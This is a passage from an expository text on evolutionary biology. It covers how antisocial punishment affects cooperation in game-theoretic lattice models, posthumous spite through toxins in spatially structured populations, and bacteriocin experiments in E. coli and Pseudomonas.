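Nakamaru's *The coevolution of altruism and punishment* describes one such model, developed with Iwasa. Individuals either cooperate or defect, and either punish defectors or don't, which gives four strategies. Nakamaru calls defectors who punish other defectors *selfish punishers*. Payoffs affect only survival in the viability version of the model and only reproduction in the fertility version.

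In the viability version, a punisher may fill its victim's place, as in the earlier lattice models where harm shortens a neighbour's life. Armao (2009), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics, Cooperation, and Costly Punishment*, worked out when this benefits the punisher. He assumed a very large population from which small groups form at random. An individual with a low payoff is more likely to copy the strategy of another member of its group.

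Under weak selection, a strategy's success in this model depends on its total payoff minus the payoff that one partner gets from it. An individual that harms each of four partners loses 4c and reduces each partner's payoff by h, so selection favours harming when h > 4c. This is Hamilton's condition for a mixed population of five. The group of five acts as the whole population because its members compete only with one another. Helping has the opposite effect, since a cooperator loses payoff by helping four partners and also strengthens its rivals.

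### What changes when anyone can be punished

*Anti-social punishment can prevent the co-evolution of punishment and cooperation* (Rand, Armao, Nakamaru and Ohtsuki, 2010) drops the assumption that only defectors can be punished. Armao's thesis lists the team's eight strategies, in which each individual either cooperates or defects, and harms cooperators, defectors, both or neither. The two that matter most here are antisocial punishers, who defect and harm only cooperators, and spiteful defectors, who defect and harm everyone.

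The table applies Armao's conditions to groups in which everyone has four partners. Cooperating lowers the actor's payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by 3, and punishing also lowers the actor's payoff by 1. The entries are the strategies that no other single strategy can invade.

| Harm h | Only defectors can be punished | Anyone can be punished |
|---|---|---|
| **Below 2** | Plain defectors | Plain defectors, antisocial punishers |
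| **2 to 4** | Plain defectors, punishing cooperators | Plain defectors, antisocial punishers, punishing cooperators |
| **Above 4** | Punishing cooperators | Spiteful defectors |

In the bottom row, adding the missing strategies replaces cooperation with spite. When only defectors can be punished, selfish punishers, who defect and punish other defectors, first invade plain defectors because h exceeds 4c. Every defector then suffers harm from all its partners, while a cooperator who punishes defectors escapes it, so punishing cooperators take over. Without selfish punishers, punishing cooperators could invade plain defectors only if the harm exceeded 11.

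Spiteful defectors block this route because they harm cooperators too, so cooperating no longer avoids the harm. According to Armao's conditions, cooperators who punish cannot invade spiteful defectors or antisocial punishers at any level of harm.

Armao found a similar obstacle in a very large population where everyone competes with everyone else. Suppose that cooperating and punishing each lower an individual's own payoff by 1, and being punished lowers it by 9. Punishing cooperators do better than plain defectors once they make up more than 20 per cent of the population, but against antisocial punishers they need more than 55 per cent. Antisocial punishers punish them back, so the more common type suffers less, and punishing cooperators need a majority however large the harm. Even when everyone is a punishing cooperator, cooperators who do not punish can become common by chance, because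 they do equally well while there is nobody to punish. Defectors can then invade.

The groups in Armao's model form anew each time, so their members are no more closely related than average, whereas neighbours on a fixed lattice are often relatives. By the weak-selection formula given earlier for effects on survival, indiscriminate harm on a lattice must exceed c(N − 1), not 4c, where N is the total population size. The thresholds in the table therefore do not apply directly to a lattice, although harm aimed at a different strategy can avoid this problem.

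Rand and colleagues' lattice result agrees with the table. Hauser, Nowak and Rand report in *Punishment does not promote cooperation under exploration dynamics* that adding antisocial punishment to the lattice model stopped cooperative mutants from invading populations of defectors under viability updating. Punishment therefore no longer helped cooperation to get started in the 2010 model.

Later models without a lattice reached similar conclusions. Hauser and colleagues studied populations in which individuals often try strategies at random. This experimentation produces as many punishers of cooperators as punishers of defectors, and their effects cancel out. In the limit of very frequent experimentation, selection against cooperation in their compulsory game was exactly as strong with the full set of punishments as with none. They also cite *Punishment can promote defection in group-structured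 populations* (Powers, Taylor and Bryson, 2012) as showing that antisocial punishment makes punishment much less effective at promoting cooperation in divided populations.

Rand and Nowak added antisocial punishment to a game that individuals could decline to join, and found that selection favoured it. Most of the antisocial punishers were loners, who stayed out of the joint project and punished those who contributed. According to *How Withheld Punishment Sustains Anti-Democratic Behavior in an Evolutionary Game* (2025), the punishment protected loners from invasion by cooperators. That paper's own model includes a similar strategy, in which the public does not defend its institutions and penalises those who do.

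### A shield of free-riders

Szolnoki and Perc (2017), in *Second-order freeriding on antisocial punishment restores the effectiveness of prosocial punishment*, argue that a lattice can remove most of the damage done by antisocial punishment. They reason that antisocial punishers also face a free-rider problem, because defectors who do not punish cooperators keep the payoff that punishers give up.

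Szolnoki and Perc placed players on a square lattice, where each has four neighbours. Every player belongs to five overlapping groups of five, one centred on itself and one on each neighbour. In each group, a cooperator contributes 1 to a common pool. The pool is multiplied by a fixed factor, and all five members share it equally, whether or not they contributed. The four strategies are plain cooperators, plain defectors, cooperators who punish defectors, and defectors who punish cooperators. Punishing costs c per target in each group, and each target loses h. (Szolnoki and Perc define the cost and fine for punishing, or being punished by, all four other members, so their values are 4c and 4h.) Players tend to copy neighbours with higher total payoffs.

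In a well-mixed population, cooperation wins only if the multiplier exceeds 5. On the lattice, cooperators can survive at lower values by forming clusters in which they mostly benefit one another. At a multiplier of 3.8 they survive without punishment, and antisocial punishment has little effect. With c at 0.1, punishing cooperators replace non-punishing ones once h exceeds about 0.06 and eliminate all defectors once it exceeds about 0.09. Antisocial punishers survive only in a narrow range of h, and only when punishing reduces their own payoff very little.

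At a multiplier of 3, cooperators cannot survive by clustering alone and need punishment. If the only strategies are punishing cooperators and antisocial punishers, cooperation dies out whatever the values of c and h. But with all four strategies present, punishing cooperators can take over the whole lattice.

Plain defectors make the difference. Three relationships hold along the borders between strategies:

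- Antisocial punishers displace punishing cooperators.
- Punishing cooperators displace plain defectors, who suffer the punishment.
- Plain defectors displace antisocial punishers, but only near cooperators.

Away from cooperators, antisocial punishers have nobody to punish, so the two types of defector do equally well. Near a cluster of punishing cooperators, both types suffer the same harm, but antisocial punishers also lose c for each cooperator they punish. Plain defectors therefore spread along the edge of the cluster and form a thin layer that shields it from antisocial punishers. The layer advances outward into the antisocial punishers while cooperators take over its inner side, so the cluster grows. Once no antisocial punishers remain, the cooperators replace the rest of the layer too.

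Szolnoki and Perc tested this by placing two clusters of punishing cooperators among antisocial punishers, with h = 0.2 and c = 0.075. The smaller cluster had a layer of plain defectors and grew until it filled the lattice, while the larger one had no such layer and shrank.

The outcome at a multiplier of 3 depends on the cost of punishing:

| Cost of punishing relative to the harm | Outcome |
|---|---|
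| **Very low** | Antisocial punishers take over |
| **Low** | Plain defectors, antisocial punishers and punishing cooperators displace one another in cycles |
| **Moderate** | Punishing cooperators take over |
| **High** | All cooperators die out |

For example, the three strategies cycle when h is 0.13 and c is about 0.016, a ratio of 8 to 1. Punishing cooperators take over when h is 0.2 and c is 0.09, a ratio of about 2.2 to 1. Surprisingly, raising the cost of punishment can help cooperators who punish. A higher cost gives plain defectors a greater advantage over antisocial punishers, but punishing cooperators then displace the plain defectors.

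### How far the reply succeeds

Szolnoki and Perc attribute the disagreement between the two models to population size. They write that Rand and colleagues' outcome depended heavily on the initial mix of strategies because the lattice was too small. On a large lattice, a successful cluster only has to form once and can then spread everywhere. The update rules do not explain the disagreement, because cooperators won in the same way, only more slowly, when Szolnoki and Perc applied the viability rule, as Rand and colleagues had.

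This is a good argument about very large populations, but the result depends heavily on population size. In one run with 640,000 players, cooperators nearly died out before one surviving cluster began to grow. Some other simulations needed up to 36 million players. Szolnoki and Perc acknowledge that in a small population, cooperators who punish would very likely die out by chance. For a band of a few dozen people or an isolated animal colony, Rand and colleagues' conclusion seems safer.

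Szolnoki and Perc also left out half of the eight strategies, including spiteful defectors. In their model, plain defectors shield cooperators from antisocial punishers because those punishers spare other defectors. Spiteful defectors would harm plain defectors too, so the model does not show that cooperators would be safe from spiteful defectors.

Other models suggest that the result depends on what punishers respond to. In *Probabilistic punishment proportional to the payoff difference* (2026), individuals punish in proportion to the difference in payoffs, and antisocial punishment then brings no evolutionary advantage and cooperators always prevail. García and Traulsen (2019), in *Evolution of coordinated punishment to enforce cooperation from an unbiased strategy space*, allowed every possible strategy and found that coordinated punishment can emerge, but coordinated antisocial punishment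 can undermine cooperation.

*The social benefits of "anti-social" punishment* finds that conditional cooperators can help sustain cooperation by punishing people who cooperate unconditionally. This could address the weakness in Armao's model, where cooperators who do not punish allow defectors to spread.

### When the punisher gets its cost back

Antisocial punishment always counts as spite under the game theorists' definition, but it counts under Patel and colleagues' stricter definition only if the punisher does not recover what it loses by punishing.

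On a lattice with viability updating, a punisher has a one in four chance of filling the place of a neighbour that dies. Its expected gain exceeds its cost when h/4 > c, or h > 4c. The spiteful defectors in the bottom row of Armao's table meet the same condition in their groups of five, so strictly speaking they are selfish rather than spiteful.

If the harm is smaller, the punisher loses on balance, and the punishment can spread only if those that fill the vacant places tend to share the punisher's strategy. The punishment is then spiteful towards cooperators and altruistic towards other antisocial punishers. In Szolnoki and Perc's model, plain defectors take advantage of this altruism, because they benefit when antisocial punishers weaken neighbouring cooperators but give up none of their own payoff to punish.

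### Do people punish cooperators?

Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, tested this with 1,120 university students in 16 cities. The students played in groups of four for ten rounds. In each round, everyone received 20 tokens and chose how many to contribute to a group project, which paid every member 0.4 tokens for each token contributed. They then saw what the others had contributed and could spend tokens to punish them. Each token spent took three from the target, so h was three times c.

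Herrmann and colleagues define antisocial punishment as punishing someone who contributed as much as the punisher or more. Students in every city did this, though there was little of it in Boston and Melbourne. In Muscat and Athens, students punished these contributors about as severely as those who had contributed less than the punisher. Contributions were much lower in cities with more antisocial punishment (rank correlation −0.90). Average contributions ranged from 29 per cent of the tokens in Athens to 90 per cent in Boston.

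Each group also played ten rounds without punishment. The option to punish raised contributions in 11 cities, though only weakly in some of them, and made no significant difference in the other five. Antisocial punishment was more severe in countries where the rule of law was weaker and where people were more tolerant of tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare dodging. These are correlations across a small number of student samples, so they do not show what caused the differences.

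Revenge is one likely motive for antisocial punishment. Across the sample, people who had received more punishment in one round did more antisocial punishment in the next, although the effect was clear in only seven cities. But participants never learned who had punished them, so they could only guess whom to retaliate against. Herrmann and colleagues also suggest that some people wanted to come out ahead of others, resented generous contributors for making them look bad, or hoped to push people who had matched their contribution into giving more.

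A wish to come out ahead of the group as a whole would not have justified the cost of punishing. A punisher who spent one token took three from one of the other three members, which lowered the average of those three by one. The punisher therefore gained two tokens relative to the target but nothing relative to the average of the others. Hamilton's condition for a group of four, h > 3c, was just short of being met, because the harm h was exactly three times the cost c.

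## Lasting damage to a shared environment

In the lattice models of punishment, the punisher and its target are alive at the same time, and the punisher may take its victim's place. An organism can also harm others by changing the environment they will live in, for example by using up a resource that recovers slowly or by releasing a toxin, as some bacteria do. Some of this harm may fall on individuals born after the actor dies. Mullon, Peña and Lehmann (2024), in *The evolution of environmentally mediated social interactions and posthumous spite*, worked out when selection favours such harm. They define *posthumous spite* as behaviour that reduces the actor's survival or reproduction in order to harm individuals who live only after it has died.

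A dead actor cannot gain from reduced competition, but others may still carry its genes. Lehmann (2008), in *The adaptive dynamics of niche constructing traits in spatially subdivided populations*, had already shown that selection can act on effects that a gene has long after its bearer dies, provided that they change the fitness of future individuals who are likely to have inherited the bearer's genes. Lehmann's example was consuming a resource, which brings a benefit now but harms later generations. *Evolutionary game theory of continuous traits from a causal perspective* describes how kinship across generations can reduce the "tragedy of the commons", in which competition ruins an environment that everyone depends on. Mullon and colleagues found that such kinship can also favour ruining the environment.

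### A substance that persists and spreads

The model population lives in D patches with n adults each, for a total population size of N = Dn. The patches form a ring, or a grid whose opposite edges join, so every patch has the same surroundings. In the simplest version, all adults reproduce and then die, their young either stay or move to another patch, and n of the young in each patch survive to adulthood.

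Each individual inherits a trait that makes it produce a beneficial substance, a harmful one or nothing. Producing either substance lowers the producer's fitness. In every generation, some of the substance moves to other patches and a fraction ε decays. The substance left in a patch raises or lowers the fecundity of all adults there equally. A substance takes effect only in the generation after its release, so it never affects its producer.

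To find the direction of selection, Mullon and colleagues follow the consequences of one individual's production forward in time. For every patch in every later generation, they multiply three quantities:

- how much of the actor's substance is there
- how much that amount changes the reproduction of the adults living there
- how much those adults' reproduction matters to the spread of the actor's genes.

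They add up the results and subtract the actor's cost.

The third quantity is a weight that extends the "value" of the lattice models to later generations. It starts from the actor's relatedness to the adults in a patch and subtracts the effect of their young on competing relatives. In the simplest life cycle, the similarity that comes from shared ancestors cancels against this competition, as in Taylor's models. Only the actor's own line of descent remains, and the weight is

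(Dp − 1)/(N − 1),

where p is the chance that a gene descended from the actor is in that patch in that generation. If the actor's descendants spread evenly over all patches, p is 1/D and the weight is zero. It is positive where descendants are more likely to live than this, and negative where they are less likely to live. The lowest possible weight is −1/(N − 1), for patches that they cannot have reached.

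Now let w be the average weight of everyone the substance affects, and let h be the *total* harm it does to all of them. Selection favours a harmful release that costs c when

−wh > c,

which is Hamilton's rule with w in place of relatedness.

### Staying in the damage or leaving it

The table applies the formula to four patterns of movement in a ring of 11 patches with 50 adults each, 550 in all, when the substance lasts for one generation. The ratios compare the total help or harm with the actor's own loss.

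| Where the young settle | Where the substance goes | Weight of those affected | Selection favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% at home, 10% in each neighbouring patch | Stays | +7.8/549 | Help above 70 |
| Half in each neighbouring patch | Stays | −1/549 | Harm above 549 |
| 80% at home, 10% in each neighbouring patch | To the two farthest patches | −1/549 | Harm above 549 |
| Evenly across all patches | Anywhere | 0 | Neither |

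In the first row, most of the actor's descendants live in the environment it leaves behind. A toxin would mainly harm them, so selection opposes it however harmful it is. Selection favours a beneficial substance if each of the 50 adults in the patch gains about 1.4 times what the producer loses by making it.

In the second row, the young escape the damage by moving away. The toxin harms 50 adults, none of them descended from the actor, and spite succeeds if each loses about 11 times as much as the actor does. The weight is the same in the third row, where the young stay at home and the toxin drifts away.

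Damage that lasts longer can undo this advantage. In the second row, the actor's grandchildren have an even chance of being back in the original patch, because each generation moves one step in either direction. The weight for that patch rises to +4.5/549 in the second generation, so a unit of harm in that generation hurts the actor's genes 4.5 times as much as a unit in the first generation helped them. By the same formula, selection does not favour spite if more than about 23 per cent of the toxin survives from one generation to the next.

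Mullon and colleagues express the general result as a correlation, in each future generation, between where the actor's descendants are likely to be and where the substance it produced is likely to be. Selection favours producing a beneficial substance if the two tend to coincide, and a harmful one if the substance tends to be where the descendants are not. Later generations count for less because less of the substance remains.

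### Patches of fifty adults

On a grid of 13 by 13 patches with 50 adults each, 8,450 in all, Mullon and colleagues found four conditions that tend to favour spite:

- the young often leave home
- the substance often leaves the patch where it was produced
- the substance decays quickly
- the young and the substance travel very different distances.

When the young and the substance both seldom leave home, selection favours helping, however far they travel when they do leave. In one set of simulations on this grid, 30 per cent of the young left home and travelled 1.54 steps on average, while all of the substance left and travelled 8 steps. The populations evolved to produce a harmful substance, and the average level of production closely matched the prediction.

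Distance matters because it lets the substance land beyond the descendants' reach. Mullon and colleagues compared these movements with an "island" pattern, in which anything that leaves a patch is equally likely to land in any other. Only help evolved under the island pattern, but either help or spite evolved when movement was over limited distances, depending on how far the substance travelled.

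The update rule, which often determines whether help or spite evolves on a lattice, had little influence here. Mullon and colleagues say this is because the effects come later, which reduces competition among the actor's own offspring, and because the substance can move independently of the individuals. However, when the substance affects survival instead of fecundity, some adults may live long enough to suffer from what they released. Harm then tends to evolve only if few adults survive from one generation to the next, especially when the substance decays slowly.

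### How much harm for how little cost?

Mullon and colleagues conclude that posthumous spite "readily evolves" and consider it noteworthy that this can happen when local populations are not small. But the size of the whole population limits spite in this model, not the size of a patch. No weight can be lower than −1/(N − 1), so the total harm must always exceed c(N − 1), which is Hamilton's condition for the whole population. On the grid of 8,450 adults, an act with a fixed cost must do more than 8,449 times as much harm in total. If the substance affects a single patch for one generation, each of the 50 adults there must lose about 169 times as much as the actor.

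Spite can meet this condition in the model because one release harms everybody in a patch and small releases have almost no cost to the producer. In the simulations, the cost rises with the fourth power of the amount produced while the harm rises in proportion to it, so halving production halves the harm but cuts the cost to a sixteenth. A small enough release therefore does enough harm relative to its cost, however large the population is. This would not hold if producing any amount had a substantial minimum cost, such as the producer's death.

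The formulas also give an estimate of the level at which toxin production settles. With the costs and harms used in the simulations and a toxin that lasts one generation, producing the toxin at that level reduces each individual's fecundity by about 0.04 per cent, but the accumulated toxin reduces everyone's fecundity to less than a millionth of what it would be in a clean environment. Every patch still has 50 adults because the model assumes that enough young always survive to fill it, and selection depends only on relative fecundity. A real population would go extinct long before production reached that level.

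Vickery and Brown (2009), in *Spite, egotism, population stability, and resource conservation*, combined a model of spite among predators with a model of their prey. Predators that risk injury to harm one another consume less prey, so spite protects the food supply and can even increase the number of predators the environment supports. They assume that spite does not destroy the prey. Their result is closer to the refusals that let a resource recover in the ultimatum game than to Mullon and colleagues' toxin, which does harm by degrading the environment.

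Mullon and colleagues also assume that every patch is alike, that movement is equally likely in both directions and that the substance follows fixed rules without chance variation. A river or a prevailing wind would break the second assumption by carrying a toxin mostly one way. In the model, mutations are rare and small, so the results apply only to gradual changes in production. Earlier work on the island pattern suggests that ignoring chance in the environment is reasonable unless patches are very small or movement is very limited, but Mullon and colleagues had not tested this for movement over limited distances.

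### Is this indiscriminate spite?

These results seem to contradict Patel and colleagues' claim that selection favours indiscriminate harm only when it benefits the actor. In the simplest version of the model, the producer loses fitness by making its toxin, dies before the toxin takes effect and does not target particular victims.

The two groups agree on what spite is. Mullon and colleagues distinguish a strong form, which lowers the actor's own fitness, from a weak form, which raises it. Their result concerns the strong form. Patel and colleagues call the weak form selfishness.

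The groups use the word "indiscriminate" differently. In Patel and colleagues' proof, it means that the victims are on average as similar to the actor as the bystanders are. Mullon and colleagues mean that the actor pays no attention to who its victims are. A toxin that drifts away from the actor's descendants is indiscriminate only in the second sense. Its victims are less similar to the actor than those who benefit from the reduced competition, which is what Patel and colleagues' formula requires for spite. The formula still holds when something other than recognition produces that difference, but their conclusion that spite requires kin discrimination is too strong unless "discrimination" includes sorting by movement.

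The last row of the table supports the rest of the argument. When the young spread evenly, the individuals harmed after the actor's death are a random sample of the next generation, so the weight of the harm is exactly zero, even in a tiny population. Harm to living individuals would still have a weight of −1/(N − 1), because the actor may fill some of the vacant places. A dead actor cannot fill them, so selection favours posthumous harm only if movement separates the victims from the actor's descendants.

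Whether a behaviour counts as spite still depends on how one divides up its effects, as Krupp (2013) argues in *How to distinguish altruism from spite (and why we should bother)*. The actor's offspring are already adults when the toxin takes effect, so the toxin can change the number of grandchildren and later descendants but not the actor's fitness as Patel and colleagues measure it. Someone who counted grandchildren as part of the actor's own success might call posthumous spite delayed selfishness when the actor's offspring compete with the victims.

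Recognition does the same sorting for conditional spite, which Smead and Forber also examine in *The coevolution of recognition and social behavior* (2016). In *The evolution of extraordinary self-sacrifice*, actors instead have information about dispersal. Mullon and colleagues' actors need no information, but movement sorts much less effectively. If half of a population of 550 carries a gene for spite and carriers can spare one another, relatedness to the victims is −1, and the harm need only exceed the cost to the actor. With sorting by movement, the total harm must exceed 549 times that cost, because movement can keep the toxin away from the actor's own descendants but not from the gene's other carriers.

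## Bacterial toxins

In the model of posthumous spite, a toxin avoids harming the producer's descendants only if movement separates them from it. Many real bacteria make toxins that don't harm their relatives even at close range. These toxins, called *bacteriocins*, are proteins that kill other bacteria, for example by making holes in their membranes or damaging their DNA. Gardner notes that all the major bacterial lineages produce bacteriocins, which, unlike other antimicrobial compounds, often kill only members of the producer's own species. The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* alone makes at least 25 kinds, called colicins.

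An *E. coli* cell releases its colicin by bursting, which kills the cell. When a strain grows without rivals, only a small fraction of its cells usually make the toxin. Some other bacteriocins may leave the cell without killing it, but making them still takes resources that could have gone into growth.

### Toxin and immunity in one package

The gene for a bacteriocin lies very close to a gene for a protein that disables the toxin, so cells almost always inherit both or neither. When a cell releases its toxin, its *clone-mates*, the genetically identical cells around it, are immune, but susceptible cells of other strains die. The producer does not need to recognise its clone-mates, because the toxin reaches every cell nearby and the immunity gene determines which ones survive.

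Biologists call this kind of gene, or group of linked genes, a *greenbeard*. It gives its carriers a distinguishing trait and causes them to treat individuals that have the trait differently from those that don't. The fire ant gene described earlier is another example.

Some bacteria escape a toxin's harm without sharing the producer's genes. Resistant strains that make no toxin gain from the death of sensitive competitors without sacrificing any fitness to kill them. Bacteriocin genes can also move between strains on plasmids, small pieces of DNA that one cell can copy into another. A rival that receives the plasmid becomes immune. The rival's immunity does not disadvantage the toxin gene, which the rival now carries, but it does disadvantage the producer's other genes.

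### Why intermediate frequency helps

Gardner, West and Buckling modelled bacteriocins in 2004, using the scale of competition introduced at the start. In their model, a cell's own strain makes up a share p of the bacteria in the area its toxin can reach. A share a of each cell's competition for resources comes from within this area, and the rest from a very large outside population in which the strain is rare.

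A randomly chosen competitor is local with probability a, and a local competitor is a clone-mate with probability p. Clone-mates, with a relatedness of 1, therefore make up a share ap of all competitors. Relatedness to the average competitor is zero by definition, so relatedness to the rest must be

R = −ap/(1 − ap).

This is the fire-ant formula with ap in place of p. If a cell loses c by making toxin and does a total harm h to other strains, Hamilton's rule gives

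h > c(1/(ap) − 1).

Spite is favoured when the harm exceeds 1/(ap) − 1 times the cost, where a is the fraction of competition that is local and p is the fraction of local cells that are clone-mates. Hamilton's condition for a small mixed population has the same form, with the population size N in place of 1/(ap). If a and p are both one half, the harm must exceed three times the cost, as in a mixed population of four, even if the area contains billions of cells.

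A larger p makes this condition easier to meet, but it also leaves fewer cells to kill. Suppose the toxin would do a total harm m if every nearby cell were susceptible. Only a share 1 − p is susceptible, so h = m(1 − p). The table shows how large m/c must be to meet the condition.

| Share of competition that is local | Strain is 10% of local cells | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **10%** | 110 | 38 | 101 |
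| **50%** | 21 | 6 | 12 |
| **90%** | 11 | 2.4 | 2.3 |

In the first two rows, spite is favoured most easily at intermediate frequency. In the last row, a strain at 90 per cent needs to inflict slightly less harm than one at 50 per cent, because most of its competitors are clone-mates that bear the same cost. But it has little to gain, because there are so few victims. When all competition is local, the strain's advantage over the average local cell is (1 − p)(pm − c), which is greatest when p is slightly above one half.

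The model also predicts what share of its resources a strain should devote to making toxin. In Gardner's numerical example, with half of the competition local, the share is about 1.4 per cent when two strains are equally common and 0.4 per cent when there are four. If 60 per cent of the competition is local, the share for two strains rises to 2.3 per cent. The model predicts no toxin production when a strain lives alone or when all competition is global.

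### Liquid and agar

In 1981, Lin Chao and Bruce Levin showed that habitat affects whether colicin-producing *E. coli* can spread when rare. They grew producers together with a sensitive strain, either in liquid or in soft agar, a gel in which each cell grows into a separate colony. In liquid, producers gained on the sensitive strain only if they started at more than about 2 per cent of the population, but in agar they gained even when they were initially rarer.

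In liquid, the toxin from a few producers spreads thinly, and most of the survivors that benefit from any deaths are sensitive cells. In agar, the toxin stays near the colony that released it. *Social evolution in micro-organisms and a Trojan horse approach to medical intervention* attributes the success of rare killers in structured habitats to this higher local concentration, which can reach an effective dose. The colony also gets the nutrients that its victims would have used.

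In the model's terms, a well-mixed flask is a single area with entirely local competition, and p is the strain's frequency in the whole flask. Producers then gain when p exceeds c/m, so a threshold of 2 per cent would correspond to a potential harm about 50 times the cost. In agar, p can be high around a colony even if the strain is rare overall. *Spite and the scale of competition* makes the more general point that local competition can help greenbeards spread.

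### Changing who competes with whom

Gardner's first model assumes that producers are very rare in the population as a whole. In 2011, Inglis and colleagues dropped this assumption. In their model, two randomly chosen cells start each patch, and a share q of the whole population makes toxin. Producers grow more slowly by c, and sensitive cells that share a patch with producers lose h. If both effects are small, producers increase when

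a(c + h)/2 + (1 − a)qh > c.

The first term is the gain from weaker competitors in the same patch, and the second is the gain from the damage that other producers do elsewhere. If the harm is ten times the cost, very rare producers can increase once more than 18 per cent of competition is local. If competition is entirely global, producers must exceed c/h, or 10 per cent of the population, to increase. This is slightly above the fire-ant threshold of c/(c + h), because producers incur the cost of making toxin even when there is nobody to harm. The scale of competition makes no difference when producers are 55 per cent of the population, and above that frequency, more local competition reduces their advantage.

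Inglis and colleagues tested the model with two strains of *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, a bacterium that infects people. One strain, PAO1, makes a bacteriocin called pyocin S2, and the other, O:9, is sensitive to it. The strains started at equal frequency. Each tube of broth received either one strain or both.

After ten hours of growth, the researchers chose bacteria to start the next set of tubes. For global competition, they first mixed the contents of all the tubes, so more productive tubes contributed more bacteria. For local competition, every tube contributed equally. They repeated this for five transfers, with six replicates of each treatment.

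| | Local competition | Global competition |
|---|---|---|
| **One strain per tube** | No significant change | Sensitive strain took over |
| **Both strains in each tube** | Producers increased | Producers increased |

Both factors had statistically significant effects overall, but mixing the strains had a much stronger effect. Inglis and colleagues describe the results as the first empirical support for the idea that local competition favours spite. The support is weaker than it sounds, because the effect of local competition tended to be larger in tubes with one strain, where the toxin had no victims. In those tubes, local competition protected the producers from the consequences of growing slowly but could not make harming others worthwhile. The model predicts only a small effect in mixed tubes at a starting frequency of 50 per cent, so a lower frequency would have tested the idea better.

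A 2004 experiment by Ashleigh Griffin and colleagues tested cooperation in the same species, with almost the same design. The bacteria cooperated by releasing *siderophores*, iron-collecting molecules that neighbouring cells can also use. Cooperation did best when each tube held one strain and competition was global, the conditions under which toxin producers died out.

Movement in nature brings toxin producers into contact with other strains, which favours spite, but it also makes competition more global, which does not. Inglis and colleagues argue that the first effect should usually be stronger. They cite a study of bacteria that live in nematode worms, in which strains interfered with each other more when the bacteria moved between groups more often.

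### The peak at intermediate frequency

Inglis and colleagues also grew PAO1 and O:9 together for 96 hours in mixtures that started at 0.1 to 99 per cent PAO1. PAO1, the toxin producer, could gain from a starting frequency of 1 per cent, but its advantage was greatest at 50 per cent. A mutant of PAO1 that does not make pyocin S2 had no such advantage at 50 per cent, so the toxin was responsible. The team had found the same pattern in an experiment published in 2009.

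This looks like the peak that the model predicts, but the experiments compared the producer's growth with that of the sensitive strain, while the model compares it with that of the average competitor, clone-mates included. In the model, the producer's lead over the sensitive strain is pm − c, which keeps rising as producers become more common. Another process must therefore have reduced the advantage at high producer frequencies in the experiments.

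One possibility is that immune cells absorb toxin that could have killed a rival. *The role of soaking in spiteful toxin production in Pseudomonas aeruginosa (2012)* tested this by comparing normal producers with a strain that does not absorb the toxin. Absorption markedly reduced the producers' success at both high and low frequencies. Small differences in the resources the two strains use may also contribute. In a later experiment, even the mutant without the toxin did slightly worse against O:9 as it became more common.

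### Toxins against free-riders

That later experiment, in *Spite Versus Cheats* (Inglis, Brown and Buckling, 2012), combined spite with cooperation. PAO1 makes both pyocin S2 and a siderophore. The researchers grew O:9 with little iron and selected six mutants that made far less siderophore but could use PAO1's. These "cheats" were still sensitive to pyocin S2.

PAO1 then competed against either the original O:9 or the cheats at starting frequencies of 0.1 to 99.9 per cent. PAO1's advantage over the original strain again peaked at intermediate frequencies, while against the cheats it did well at both intermediate and high frequencies. The PAO1 mutant that makes siderophore but no toxin did worse against the cheats than against the original O:9.

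Inglis and colleagues suggest two reasons for the change. When cooperators are common, plentiful siderophore speeds up their growth, so the fixed loss of fitness from making toxin matters less. Cheats can also multiply by exploiting the cooperators, which moves the population back towards the intermediate frequencies at which toxins work best.

Bacteria that poison one another grow less, so Gardner's model predicts that an infection should do least damage to its host when toxin producers are at intermediate frequency. Infections in caterpillars followed this pattern in the 2009 experiment. In the 2012 experiment, the researchers injected 20 caterpillars with each mixture of PAO1 and cheats. The infections were mildest when PAO1 started at 1 or 50 per cent, and caterpillars died sooner when it started at 99 per cent. Infections with few producers were still mild because there was little siderophore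 to support growth.

Because the toxin harms only the cheats here, it acts as a punishment and faces the same second-order free-rider problem as punishment on a lattice. *An experimental study of strong reciprocity in bacteria* (Inglis, West and Buckling, 2014) found that cooperators that punish can invade a population of cheats only when the genes for cooperation and punishment are tightly linked.

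The two traits are also physically connected, because pyocin S2 enters a cell through the main receptor that takes up PAO1's siderophore. A strain that evolves to exploit this siderophore may therefore become vulnerable to the toxin.

### Does the producer really lose?

In *Science News*, Milius reports that West regards bacteriocins as one of the best examples of spite. But a producing strain may just be helping itself, because most of its cells survive and gain from the death of their competitors. Gardner accepts that this could be called "selfishness at the level of the clonal lineage" but thinks a cell that destroys itself to release the toxin is certainly spiteful.

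Whether toxin production is spiteful depends on which individual counts as the actor. In the 2011 model, c is the loss in growth of a whole strain within its patch. If the actor is the cell that started the strain, all its clone-mates are its descendants. Whenever toxin production succeeds, that cell leaves more descendants than it would have without the toxin, so the behaviour is selfish by Patel and colleagues' definition. If the actor is one cell among a billion in a grown culture, it can expect to fill only about a billionth of the places that its toxin opens. Any substantial cost is then a net loss to that cell, and the benefit goes to its clone-mates.

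A cell that bursts to release toxin cannot gain from the deaths it causes, but it loses offspring only if it would otherwise have reproduced. In *E. coli*, DNA damage increases colicin production. A badly damaged cell might have died anyway, in which case bursting hardly reduces its number of offspring. Many colicins also damage DNA themselves, so an attack can cause cells of another colicin-producing strain to release their own toxin.

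Making pyocin S2 is less certain to harm the cell, because biologists do not know whether a cell must burst to release it. In 2011, Inglis and colleagues found that PAO1 grew more slowly than O:9 when each strain grew alone, while the mutant without the toxin did not, which suggests that making the toxin slows growth. In 2012, however, Inglis and colleagues compared PAO1 directly with the mutant and found no significant difference in growth when each grew alone.

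To show that releasing toxin lowers a cell's lifetime fitness, researchers would need to follow individual cells. They could compare how many surviving descendants toxin-releasing cells leave with how many are left by clone-mates in the same surroundings that release none. The count would have to continue long enough to include any benefit from reduced competition. Cells that burst should be compared with equally damaged cells that cannot burst.

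A simpler test would put PAO1, its immune mutant and the sensitive strain in the same well-mixed tube. Both immune types would benefit equally from the deaths of sensitive cells, so a difference in their growth would show how much growth PAO1 loses on average by making the toxin. The 2011 and 2012 experiments instead compared PAO1 and the mutant in separate competitions against O:9, so their results combine this loss with the toxin's benefits.

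### Wasp soldiers and fire ants

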